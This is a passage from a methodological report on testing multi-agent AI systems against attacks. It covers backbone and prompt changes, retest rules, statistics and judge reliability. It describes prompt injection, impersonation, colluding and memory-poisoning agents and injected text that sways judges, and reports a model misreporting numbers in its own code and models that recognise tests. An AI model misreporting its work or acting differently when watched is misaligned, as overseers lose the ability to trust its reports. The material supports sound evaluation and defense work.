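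Removing an agent from the system needs a separate test. The evaluator could remove a researcher agent after it has written to shared memory and received access to a paid data service, then try its credentials and search the memory for its notes. If the credentials still work, the system took the agent out of the conversation but didn't revoke its access. If the planner still relies on one of the notes, the researcher can influence the next task, and the system can no longer respond by lowering its trust score.

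## Changing the models and the prompts

A five-agent system can behave differently after its operator replaces a backbone or rewrites a role prompt, even if its roles, tools and tasks stay the same. Operators often make such changes to save money or because a provider has retired the old model. The test specification covers one dated backbone version and one set of prompts, so after each change someone has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

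### Whose model changes

An evaluator can change the backbone model of every agent, of one role, or of the attacker. Many experiments change every agent's model at once, including the attacker's. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tests an insider who poisons shared memory, and runs every agent in an experiment, including the insider, on the same model (GPT-5.4 nano or Gemma 4 31B). If the attack works better with one model, the honest agents may be easier to fool, or the insider may be a better manipulator. Testing honest agents on each model against an attacker on each model, four combinations in all, would separate the two explanations.

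Two studies disagree about whether GPT-4o resists attacks better than GPT-4o-mini. In ACIArena, An and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had a lower average attack success rate than the more capable GPT-4o for all three attacker goals. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. They asked a leader agent to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe while an advisor insisted on a wrong friction formula. A GPT-4o-mini leader accepted the advisor's answer in 43% of 30 trials, and a GPT-4o leader never did.

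Wiesmeier and colleagues changed the leader's model, whereas in some ACIArena attacks the backbone model also runs the malicious agent. A more capable model may be better at carrying out the attack. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks also differ, but rerunning ACIArena with the malicious agent fixed on one model would test it.

The GPT-4o leader was never misled in 30 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to 12%. Wiesmeier and colleagues counted a leader as misled only if it gave the advisor's particular wrong answer. GPT-4o answered correctly in only 62% of trials, so it was often wrong in some other way.

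TAMAS shows how much the choice of backbone matters for each type of attack. The table gives the lowest and highest ASRs that Kavathekar and colleagues found among ten backbones, with 50 cases for each.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 70–94% | 40–92% |
| Impersonation | 44–90% | 40–98% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 4–58% | 18–80% |
| Byzantine agent | 20–60% | 26–66% |
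| Contradicting agents | 4–18% | 16–32% |
| Colluding agents | 2–12% | 6–34% |

(The 34% for collusion is the doubtful Llama-3.1-8B figure. The next highest is 16%.)

No choice of backbone would have protected Magentic-One from direct prompt injection, but the choice made a large difference for indirect injection. Indirect injection succeeded least often with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, at 4%, but that model made only 21% of the required tool calls on harmless tasks, so it may have been too incapable to carry out the attack. GPT-4o's 8% is more impressive because it made 79% of those calls.

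How often a model refuses can also depend on the system around it. Flash-Lite refused 52% of direct injections in Round Robin but 4% in Magentic-One. GPT-4o had a lower ASR than GPT-4o-mini for indirect injection in all three AutoGen configurations, but a higher ASR for Byzantine agents in two of them. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and showing that a ranking has reversed requires a separate statistical test.

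A new version of the same model can change the results a lot or hardly at all. The credential-stealing attack in *From Monoliths to Swarms* was far less successful with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, but almost equally successful with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

### Role prompts

An and colleagues tested a blocking attack on agents with different role profiles written by GPT-4o. Under the same topology, the attack went from near-perfect success to little effect. One profile told agents to check other agents' claims carefully and cite evidence whenever they could. Another made them specialists in advanced mathematics, and a third made them software architects who review code. Because these profiles describe different jobs, the experiment shows that an agent's job affects how well an attack works, but not that rewording the same job would change the result.

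Wiesmeier and colleagues made smaller changes to their leader's standard prompt, which included a warning about misleading advice and an instruction to keep responses concise. Without the warning, the leader accepted the wrong answer in every trial, compared with 43% of trials with it. Without the instruction to be concise, it rejected the wrong answer in up to 87% of trials, compared with 47% with it. They suspect that a leader allowed to write at length solves the problem itself before it considers the advice.

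An operator might well add "be concise" to every role prompt to reduce costs, without thinking of it as a security change. The evaluator should test such style instructions along with the obvious security instructions.

### Paraphrases and how to check them

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February 2026, measure how well agents cope with rephrased instructions. They tested only single agents, and without any attacks. Their prompt robustness score is

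R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original prompts, 1)

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task prompt in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original prompts and 72% with the paraphrases scores 0.9, the ratio of the two rates. The tests covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 airline customer service tasks (τ-bench).

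Most models handled simulated tool failures and reformatted data well but varied widely in prompt robustness. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a misreading. On GAIA, a misread question can lead to a different web search and then to further errors. The newest models were only modestly better than older ones.

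The score can miss effects of rephrasing that cancel out. If paraphrases make an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the score is still 1. A ratio is also awkward for attack success, because a rise from 1% to 4% quadruples the rate but adds only three percentage points. For security tests, it is better to report the change in percentage points and the result for the worst paraphrase, since a user may write that one.

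A paraphrase also has to keep the task the same, and two of the paper's examples don't quite do this. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. In the other example, a traveler's "3 checked bags" become three bags that the traveler will have "with me", which could change the baggage fee.

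To check a paraphrase, the evaluator can list every fact, limit and required output in the original, then ask someone who hasn't seen the original to make the same list from the paraphrase. The paraphrase fails if an item is missing or if it adds a hint. A correct answer to the original should also pass the paraphrase's success check. The tested agents' success on the task is a poor measure of the paraphrase's accuracy, because a brittle agent can fail on a faithful paraphrase.

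Role prompts need a similar list, covering the agent's job, its permissions, when it should refuse, and how it should treat other agents' messages. An and colleagues' three profiles would fail a check against this list, as would removing the warning from the leader's prompt in Wiesmeier and colleagues' study. Both are useful tests of a changed role, but evaluators shouldn't report them as tests of wording. Evaluators should keep the attacker's text fixed while rewording the other prompts.

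### Format, order and sampling

Changing the message format can affect a defense even if the content stays the same. If the researcher's notes become structured records instead of prose, the coder may work equally well with them, but a screening model tuned on prose may flag them. The evaluator should check that the new format keeps every field, especially each note's source.

Changing the speaking order leaves the user's task the same but changes what each agent has read before it answers. In Wiesmeier and colleagues' experiments, a leader with one supportive and one misleading advisor was never misled when the supportive advisor spoke first, but was misled in 30% of trials when the misleading advisor did. With two misleading advisors and one supportive one, moving the supportive advisor from second place to first cut the rate from 27% to 0%. The paper reports both 30% and 46.7% for what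 seems to be the same two-advisor team, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An evaluator who always puts the malicious agent last could miss this effect entirely.

Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses words, without changing the task. Wiesmeier and colleagues found no significant effect from three such settings, including temperature, but with 30 trials per setting they could easily have missed a moderate one.

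Repeated runs can differ even with the temperature set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever a model allowed it, ran each task five times, and found that agents often succeeded in one run and failed in another. They score each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. A single different result after a model change may therefore be ordinary variation.

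### Mixed and uniform teams

Using different backbone models can make agents' errors more independent, but whether this improves security depends on how many agents an attack has to fool. Suppose an attack reaches three agents and each falls for it in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the attack fools at least one agent in about 27% of cases and all three in 0.1%. If the agents always fail together, both figures are 10%. Independent errors therefore help the defender when the attack must fool all three agents, but help the attacker when fooling one is enough.

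| The attack succeeds if it fools | All three fail in the same cases | They fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 10% | 27.1% |
| At least two agents | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three agents | 10% | 0.1% |

Independence helps a majority vote, and it helps a chain in which an attack succeeds only if every agent passes on the malicious instruction. It hurts when any one agent can do the damage, for example when each agent can read and send confidential files. Real teams fall between the two columns, since different models share some weaknesses.

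*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* has some of the best evidence for mixing models. Three agents debated 262 math questions and 682 science questions for five rounds each, with three runs of each question. The table shows the share of questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first but at least one of them got wrong by the end.

| Honest agents and questions | No malicious agent | One malicious agent, same model | Same attack, with gpt-oss-120b replacing one honest agent |
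|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, math | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, math | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The honest replacement helped in all three settings, but diversity may not be the reason. For the Llama team in particular, the gain may come from gpt-oss-120b being better at math. The last column also includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so it reflects both how steady that model is and how well it protects its partner. Testing a uniform team of gpt-oss-120b agents with one malicious member would help separate the effect of diversity from that of ability.

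The same paper shows what happens if the newcomer is malicious. By the last round, the honest Llama agents had an accuracy of 42% in a uniform team, 71% with an honest gpt-oss-120b peer and 22% with a malicious one. From these figures, adding the peer raises expected accuracy only if the chance that it is malicious is below 59%:

(71 − 42) / (71 − 22) = 0.59

The paper's own calculation gives a much higher break-even point, about 98%. It uses the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which was already 89% in the uniform team and so could not rise much. Both break-even points are far above the risk most operators would accept, and the calculation covers only wrong answers, not stolen data or malicious packages.

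A weaker agent can be an easy target even if it is honest. Wiesmeier and colleagues' results suggest that moving the deciding role from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini may make the whole team easier to mislead. In the five-agent system, moving the coder to a cheaper model would add diversity but might weaken the only agent that can install packages.

The debate experiments don't test an attacker who picks the weakest member. An evaluator can test this by attacking each member of the mixed team in turn and reporting the worst result. The comparison should include a uniform team for each backbone in the mix, because a mixed team may do better than the weaker uniform team and worse than the stronger one.

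### Defenses that depend on the backbone

Some defenses work only with certain kinds of models. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) detects malicious behavior from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Hosted models usually don't provide access to these. The paper also leaves teams of agents built on different models to future work, so an operator who mixes models for safety might have to give up this detector.

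Defenses that read only messages can depend on the backbone too. A detector may have learned what one model's normal messages look like, and a trust threshold may suit one model's usual rate of false alarms. The evaluator can test for this by swapping the backbone, keeping the defense frozen, and running ordinary tasks without an attack. If honest agents' trust scores fall, the evaluator can retune the thresholds on development tasks and test again on new ones. If retuning works, the operator has to repeat it with every upgrade; otherwise, the defense relies on something specific to the old model.

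Keeping the backbone model secret is weak protection. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who controlled two of ten agents but didn't know the manager's model, its rule for combining answers or the honest agents' responses. The attacker practiced on a substitute system that used other models. When the manager summarized the group's answers on news tasks, the system still gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 49% of the time.

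### Hosted models that change without notice

A provider can change a hosted model, or the filters around it, without changing the name customers use. Choosing a dated version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic regression tests of reliability that send an alert when a result changes by a statistically significant amount. They also want organizations to assess the effect of each new model or prompt before deploying it, because even a minor edit can change behavior.

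An unannounced update can also spoil an experiment. If the evaluator runs the undefended system on Monday and the defended one on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the defense. Alternating between the two systems spreads the update's effect across both. The evaluator should also save the version identifier and time of every model call, and repeat a few early cases at the end.

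### A retest rule for the five-agent system

How much of the evaluation to repeat after a change depends on whether the change affects an agent that can cause the harm, an agent that reads the attacker's text, or part of the defense. A full rerun repeats all seven comparison runs from the test specification, with a newly tuned attacker and unused tasks. A partial rerun repeats only runs 1 to 4, also with a newly tuned attacker and unused tasks. These four runs show whether the claim still holds, and runs 5 to 7 mainly help explain why. The regression set is a small collection of saved cases.

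| Change | What to rerun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New backbone or version for all agents | Full | It changes the attacker's targets, the jurors and, in test B, the malicious researcher. |
| New backbone for the coder or researcher | Full | The coder can install packages. The researcher reads the attacker's page and is the attacker in test B. |
| New screening model, trust rule or threshold | Full | This is a new defense, and the old attack was tuned to the old one. |
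| Role prompt with new duties, permissions, warnings or style instructions | Full | Changes like these had large effects on Wiesmeier and colleagues' leader. |
| New backbone for the planner or reviewer | Partial | Both vote on doubtful notes, but neither can browse or install anything. |
| Reworded role prompt with the same meaning, new message format or new speaking order | Partial | The change may affect which messages agents believe or the screening model flags. |
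| New backbone for the aggregator | Runs 1 and 2, plus the regression set | It can spoil the final answer, but it acts after the coder has finished. |
| New sampling settings | Regression set | The effect is probably small, but the evidence is thin. |
| No known change to a hosted model | Regression set every week | The provider may have changed it without notice. |

The regression set could contain 20 attacks that succeeded before, 20 that the defense only just stopped, and 20 harmless tasks that almost triggered a quarantine. The close cases are useful because a small change in behavior can reverse their results. If a result changes, the evaluator should repeat that case several times and, if the change persists, do the next larger rerun. Small changes to the system can add up, so the operator should also do a partial rerun after every five changes that needed only the regression set.

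Passing the regression set doesn't show that the 5% claim still holds for the new model. Jain and colleagues' replay experiment showed that attacks that beat one model often fail against another, so a new backbone could look much safer on saved attacks only because nobody has attacked it properly yet. The evaluator should also finish any comparisons with the old backbone before the provider retires it, because nobody can rerun those controls afterward.

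## Deciding how many runs to make and reporting uncertainty

Suppose the coder installs the attacker's package in 2 of 50 attacked runs. The measured rate is 4%, below the 5% limit in the test specification, but a system with a true rate of 2% or 13% could plausibly have given the same result. Before the test, evaluators should work out how wide this range of plausible rates will be, because it determines how many runs they need.

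### Where the variation comes from

A measured rate can change if the evaluator uses other tasks, another attack text, reworded prompts or another backbone. Random sampling can also change it between identical runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score in two:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance within a case

Rerunning the same 50 cases measures only the variance within cases. Even if every rerun gave identical results, 50 other cases might give a different rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing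 allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the adjusted intervals separated none.

Variance between runs of the same case also matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents built on three models. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen.

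Repeated runs of one case give less information than the same number of independent cases, because an attack that worked once on a task is likely to work on it again. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between cases, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting it as a measure of stability. K runs of one case are as informative about the average as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent cases, the same formula as for correlated votes. If ρ is 0.5, running 50 cases five times each takes 250 runs but is only as informative as about 83 independent cases.

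Translations and paraphrases of one attack are related in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a math test that asks each question in ten languages. Grouping each question's translations in the calculation made the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, 1.9 times as large. On a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage made it three times as large.

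Evaluators choose attacks deliberately instead of drawing them at random. An interval based on four attacks therefore describes only those attacks on similar tasks.

### An interval for one rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula for a rate p measured on n independent cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each TAMAS percentage is based on 50 cases, so an ASR of 50% has an uncertainty of about ±14 points. Halving that uncertainty requires four times as many cases.

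The formula breaks down for the low rates that a good defense should produce. If no attack succeeds, it gives 0% ± 0, however few cases there were. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 cases. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is

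(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 0% to 7.1% for no successes in 50 cases, and 1.1% to 13.5% for two.

To support the claim that breaches occur in at most 5% of runs, the evaluator needs an upper confidence limit on the breach rate no higher than 5%. With a one-sided 95% limit, that means zero breaches in 59 runs, at most one in 93, or at most five in 208. A system with a true breach rate of 2% meets the claim but would pass the 59-run test only 30% of the time, compared with 76% for the 208-run test. The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the system passes makes a false pass more likely.

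If cases have several runs or paraphrases, the evaluator can calculate an interval by resampling whole cases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions. The evaluator draws cases at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn case together, and recalculates the rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *evalci* (2026) provides software for clustered and paired comparisons. Resampling needs plenty of cases and at least a few successes, since resampling 50 failures always gives a success rate of zero.

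### Comparing two models on the same cases

TAMAS appears to show GPT-4 and GPT-4o changing places under indirect prompt injection. The intervals below treat the two models' results as independent.

| Configuration | GPT-4 ASR | GPT-4o ASR | GPT-4o minus GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 36% | 8% | −28 points | −43 to −13 |
| Round Robin | 36% | 50% | +14 points | −5 to +33 |

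GPT-4o has a clear advantage in Magentic-One, but the data don't establish that it is worse in Round Robin, where the result is also compatible with it being slightly better. The gap between the models changes by 42 points from one configuration to the other, with an interval of about 17 to 67, so the configuration does seem to affect the models differently.

Kavathekar and colleagues also published intervals that they calculated by resampling the five task domains. In Magentic-One, these were 19% to 53% for GPT-4 and 0% to 18% for GPT-4o, so the gap survives, though five domains are too few for a precise interval. (The table of intervals labeled Swarm repeats the Magentic-One values, so it shouldn't be used for Swarm.)

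Because both models faced the same 50 cases, a paired comparison would be more informative. It uses only the cases where the results differ. If an attack succeeds only against model A in b cases and only against model B in c cases, then

difference = (b − c) / n
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In Round Robin, the attack succeeded in 25 cases against GPT-4o and 18 against GPT-4. If the 18 were all among the 25, the models would differ in only seven cases, all of them successes against GPT-4o alone, and the interval for the difference would be 4 to 24 points. If the overlap were as small as possible, the models would differ in 43 cases and the interval would run from −11 to 39. The same two totals could therefore give an interval that excludes zero or one that includes it, which is a good reason to publish results case by case.

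Averaging repeated runs can make a paired comparison even more sensitive. Wang estimates that on a test with 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller's sample-size formula shows how demanding the other part of the specification's claim is, that the defense costs at most 3 points of benign utility. For one run per task, an 80% chance of detecting a loss of δ requires approximately

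n = 7.85 × (share of tasks whose result changes) / δ²

If the defense changes the result on 10% of tasks, detecting a three-point loss takes about 870 tasks, each run with and without the defense. With 50 tasks, the evaluator could reliably detect only losses of about 13 points or more.

### A perfect score on 43 attacks

*AgentShield* (May 2026), the defense that places fake tools and credentials within a single agent's reach, reports that no adaptive attack evaded it on commercial models. The test comprised 1,728 runs, but two of the four models were open-weight. On GPT-5-mini, no attack succeeded, so the defense had nothing to detect. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 of 429 attempts succeeded, and the defense detected all 43.

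If those 43 successes were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of successful attacks that the defense misses would be

1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 6.7%

(Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.) But the successes came from only 48 attacks, each tried three times in each of three languages. Each attack could succeed up to nine times, so all 43 successes could have come from as few as five attacks. With five independent cases and no misses, the upper limit is 45%. The right limit is between 7% and 45%, depending on how many different attacks succeeded and how similar their repeats were.

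The defense did worse against ordinary attacks on the same model, detecting 117 of the 129 that succeeded. At that miss rate, it would detect 43 independent attacks in a row only about 1.5% of the time. The adaptive attacks were therefore probably easier to detect than the ordinary ones, which suggests they weren't a strong test. On the open-weight models, 5 of 17 successful attacks evaded detection with Llama 3.3 70B and 2 of 24 with DeepSeek-V3.

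The false-alarm result has a similar problem. There were no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, and the published upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.79%. The runs covered 97 tasks, each repeated five times. If repeats of a task always give the same result, the limit rises to 3.8%.

### What a 2% rate means for a persistent attacker

Like the earlier attacker with 20 attempts at 5%, one with 50 independent attempts at 2% succeeds at least once 64% of the time:

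1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

But an average of 2% can also come from a few vulnerable cases, which makes repetition much less useful.

| Pattern behind the 2% average | Cases with at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt on every case has a 2% chance | 64% |
| 10 cases in 100 have a 20% chance per attempt, the rest none | 10% |
| 2 cases in 100 always fail, the rest never do | 2% |

Running each case once can't distinguish these patterns. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 cases, finds two successful attacks and reruns each of them ten times. If the attack always works on those two cases, all 20 reruns will succeed. If it has a 2% chance of working on any case, probably none or one will. The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the other cases, because some may be vulnerable even though the attack failed the first time.

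Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two results for k runs of each task: how often at least one run succeeds and how often all of them do. When the tasks are attacks, a large gap between the two means that an attacker can succeed more often by retrying. A small gap doesn't mean the system is safe, because an attacker may be able to identify the cases where the attack always works and target those.

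### Dividing a fixed budget

When estimating an average success rate, running new cases usually reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases. With 100 runs, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for 100 cases run once, 5.8 for 50 cases run twice and 7.6 for 20 cases run five times. Repeats make sense when new cases are hard to write, when the evaluator has run out of them, or when the attacker can try again.

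A small pilot study can show where else to spend runs. Messing varied the factors together, testing several levels of each, and estimated how much each contributed to the variance. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice test with no judge, the questions accounted for about 80%. Because the main sources of variance can differ between evaluations, the evaluator needs a pilot on its own system.

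On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full grid of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

For the five-agent system, a full grid of four attacks, four environments, three backbones and three prompt wordings has 144 combinations. A budget of 2,000 runs allows about 14 runs for each, which leaves an uncertainty of ±26 points around a rate of 50%. Averages are much more precise, since each backbone's average would include about 670 runs. A full grid is therefore efficient for comparing averages but poor for finding one dangerous combination.

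A grid is worth running when it has few combinations, each run takes few resources to score, and the factors probably interact, as model and configuration did in TAMAS. In a two-by-two grid, measuring how much one factor changes the other's effect takes four times as many runs as measuring either factor's average effect with the same precision. It is often better to cross only the two factors that the pilot suggests will interact.

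The following plan divides 2,000 scored attack runs. The attacker's practice attempts and the harmless runs for measuring utility are extra.

| Purpose | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 development tasks on every combination of 3 attacks, 2 environments, 2 backbones and 2 prompt wordings | 240 |
| Test the 5% claim | 400 new tasks, once each, with the defense | 400 |
| Matched control | 160 of those tasks without the defense | 160 |
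| One change at a time | 2 other attacks, 2 shifts, 2 backbones and 2 prompt wordings, each on the same 75 tasks | 600 |
| Suspected interaction | Two levels of each of two factors, 75 tasks per combination | 300 |
| Fresh reruns | The two worst conditions, each on 150 new tasks | 300 |

With 400 runs, the result supports the 5% claim if there are at most 12 breaches, and a system with a true rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time. Estimates from the runs with one change are much less precise. At a rate of 10%, the uncertainty with 75 tasks is about ±7 points, so 75 tasks are enough to find a large failure but not to show that a backbone meets the 5% limit.

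### The average, the spread and the worst condition

An average ASR of 10% across ten conditions could mean about 10% in each, or 2% in nine and 82% in the tenth. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score to avoid hiding such extremes, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The evaluator should report the ASR in the worst condition as well as the average, and name that condition.

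The spread indicates how far the average might be from the rate in the operator's own setting, though some of it will be due to chance. In Magentic-One, the TAMAS collusion attack succeeded in 2% to 12% of cases depending on the backbone, with an average of 4.2%. If all ten backbones had a true rate of 4.2%, the highest measured rate would average about 9% and would reach 12% in roughly one experiment in six. The backbones may therefore be equally vulnerable to this attack. For indirect injection, the range of 4% to 58% is far too wide to be due to chance. To estimate the real spread, the evaluator can subtract the variance expected from sampling, p(1 − p)/n, from the variance of the measured rates.

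Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates it, just as picking the best of many attack templates does. Suppose ten conditions all have a true ASR of 10%, and the evaluator makes 50 independent runs in each. The highest measured rate will average about 17%, although no condition is worse than any other. Messing gives an approximate formula for this inflation:

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

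K is the number of conditions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each result, and the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten conditions, the expected maximum of the Zs is 1.54, so with σ at 4.2 points the inflation is about 6.5 points. The same effect inflates a defense's reported performance when a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result.

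The correction is again to rerun the condition on new tasks and report only the new rate. In the example, the rerun would average 10%. Combining it with the original 50 runs would bring back some of the bias. The rerun can still underestimate the worst case, because noise may have led the evaluator to pick the wrong condition. Rerunning the two or three worst conditions reduces this risk, but reporting only the highest of the new rates reintroduces a smaller version of the original bias.

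## Checking that the scores measure security

Confidence intervals account for chance, but they can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a run of the five-agent system counts as safe whenever the reviewer reports no unfamiliar package. With enough runs, the evaluator would know precisely how often the reviewer reports an unfamiliar package, but not how often the coder installed the attacker's package.

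### Outcomes verified outside the defended system

The evaluator should judge whether an attack succeeded from a record that neither the agents nor the defense can change. For the package attack, a separate program can list the installed packages before and after each run. For data theft, the evaluator can plant a different fake password in each case and search all outgoing traffic for it. The search could miss the password if an agent encodes it, so a person should also inspect any connection to the attacker's server.

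An agent's account of its own work is poor evidence, even when detailed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, in environments that tempt a model to cheat. A closer look showed that the model had materially misreported numbers in its own code, although its written account had made the graders seem to be flagging honest runs by mistake.

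Tool calls also need realistic consequences. The tools in TAMAS are simulated and return fixed messages. In one published example, the tool for posting to the social platform X takes no input and always reports success. Kavathekar and colleagues can therefore count calls, but a call can't fail because of a missing permission or a malformed request, as it might in a real system. The simulation could also miss harm that depends on a real result, such as a second agent using a stolen login token.

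Yang and colleagues found that many of the 44 evaluations they audited rely on synthetic tasks, and that ten use deception games or negotiations. They recommend that evaluators state how they verified each result. A more realistic test would give the agents a private copy of a mail server or database, where calls take arguments, sometimes fail, and change data that an outside program can inspect.

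### Errors by language model judges

Some harms, such as misleading advice, leave no clear trace in a tool log, so evaluators often have a language model judge them. Kavathekar and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its verdicts with their own labels on 140 logs. Its F1 score averaged 89% across the six attacks. The score was 100% for direct and indirect prompt injection, 90% for impersonation and colluding agents, 80% for Byzantine agents and 75% for contradicting agents.

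The average F1 overstates the judge's accuracy on the attacks it was used to score, because the success rates for injection and impersonation came from tool calls in the logs. For the other three attacks, the average F1 was 82%. If the 75% F1 refers to identifying successful attacks, the judge made about two errors for every three successes it identified correctly. F1 doesn't show whether those errors were misses or false positives, so readers can't use it to correct the published rates.

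Judges can be much less accurate on the outputs of adversarial attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), where guessing would give 50%.

Human labelers saw only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to difficult outputs. Even so, the labelers rated only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

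False positives matter most when an attacker can try many times. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 responses per request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would report a success on 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. On one model, correcting for false positives took this attack from the highest success rate among those compared to the lowest. An adaptive attacker that uses a judge to guide its search can exploit the same errors, so the final score should be based on evidence other than that judge's verdicts.

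A panel of judges is not a reliable solution, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. This ignores successes that the judge missed. Labeling a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs allows a full correction:

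true rate = flagged share × share confirmed + unflagged share × share missed

Suppose a judge flags 12% of runs, people confirm 70% of those, and they find that 3% of the unflagged runs were also successes:

0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.03 = 11%

Without the second term, the result would be 8.4%. The evaluator needs separate samples for defended and undefended runs, because a defense can change how the agents write and therefore how often the judge is wrong. The labelers shouldn't know which runs had the defense.

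### Injected text that influences the judge

A judge that reads a whole conversation also reads what the attacker wrote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which optimized attacks made judges classify 100% of harmful outputs as safe. It cites another in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If the judge and the defense's screening model share a backbone, text that gets past the defense may also fool the judge, and the test would record a successful attack as a failed one.

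To measure this influence, the evaluator can take traces with human labels and add a harmless remark claiming that the run was safe. The judge's verdicts should stay the same. Showing the judge only the agents' actions and their results, without the conversation, is safer still, but this won't work if the harmful outcome is a message.

### Attack labels and tuning on test cases

A defense can appear to detect attacks when it is actually using labels exposed in the test data. The label may be in a data field, a file name or the order of the cases. To check for this, the evaluator can shuffle the labels while leaving each case's text unchanged. If the defense's decisions change, it is using the labels. This test doesn't detect clues in the text or tool names, so the evaluator should also check that the defense receives only what it would receive in ordinary use.

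Test cases can also leak if a developer adjusts a threshold after each test. To catch this, the evaluator can log every run on the scored cases and write some new cases after freezing the defense. If the defense does much worse on the new cases while the undefended system does about the same, the developer has probably tuned the defense to the old ones.

### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It can undermine a security test because an agent that refuses a planted instruction in a test might follow it in ordinary use. Searching the agents' messages for remarks about testing isn't enough to detect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above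 70%. Such classifiers may be detecting differences in format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, therefore separates recognition from its effect on behavior.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly. In another experiment, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

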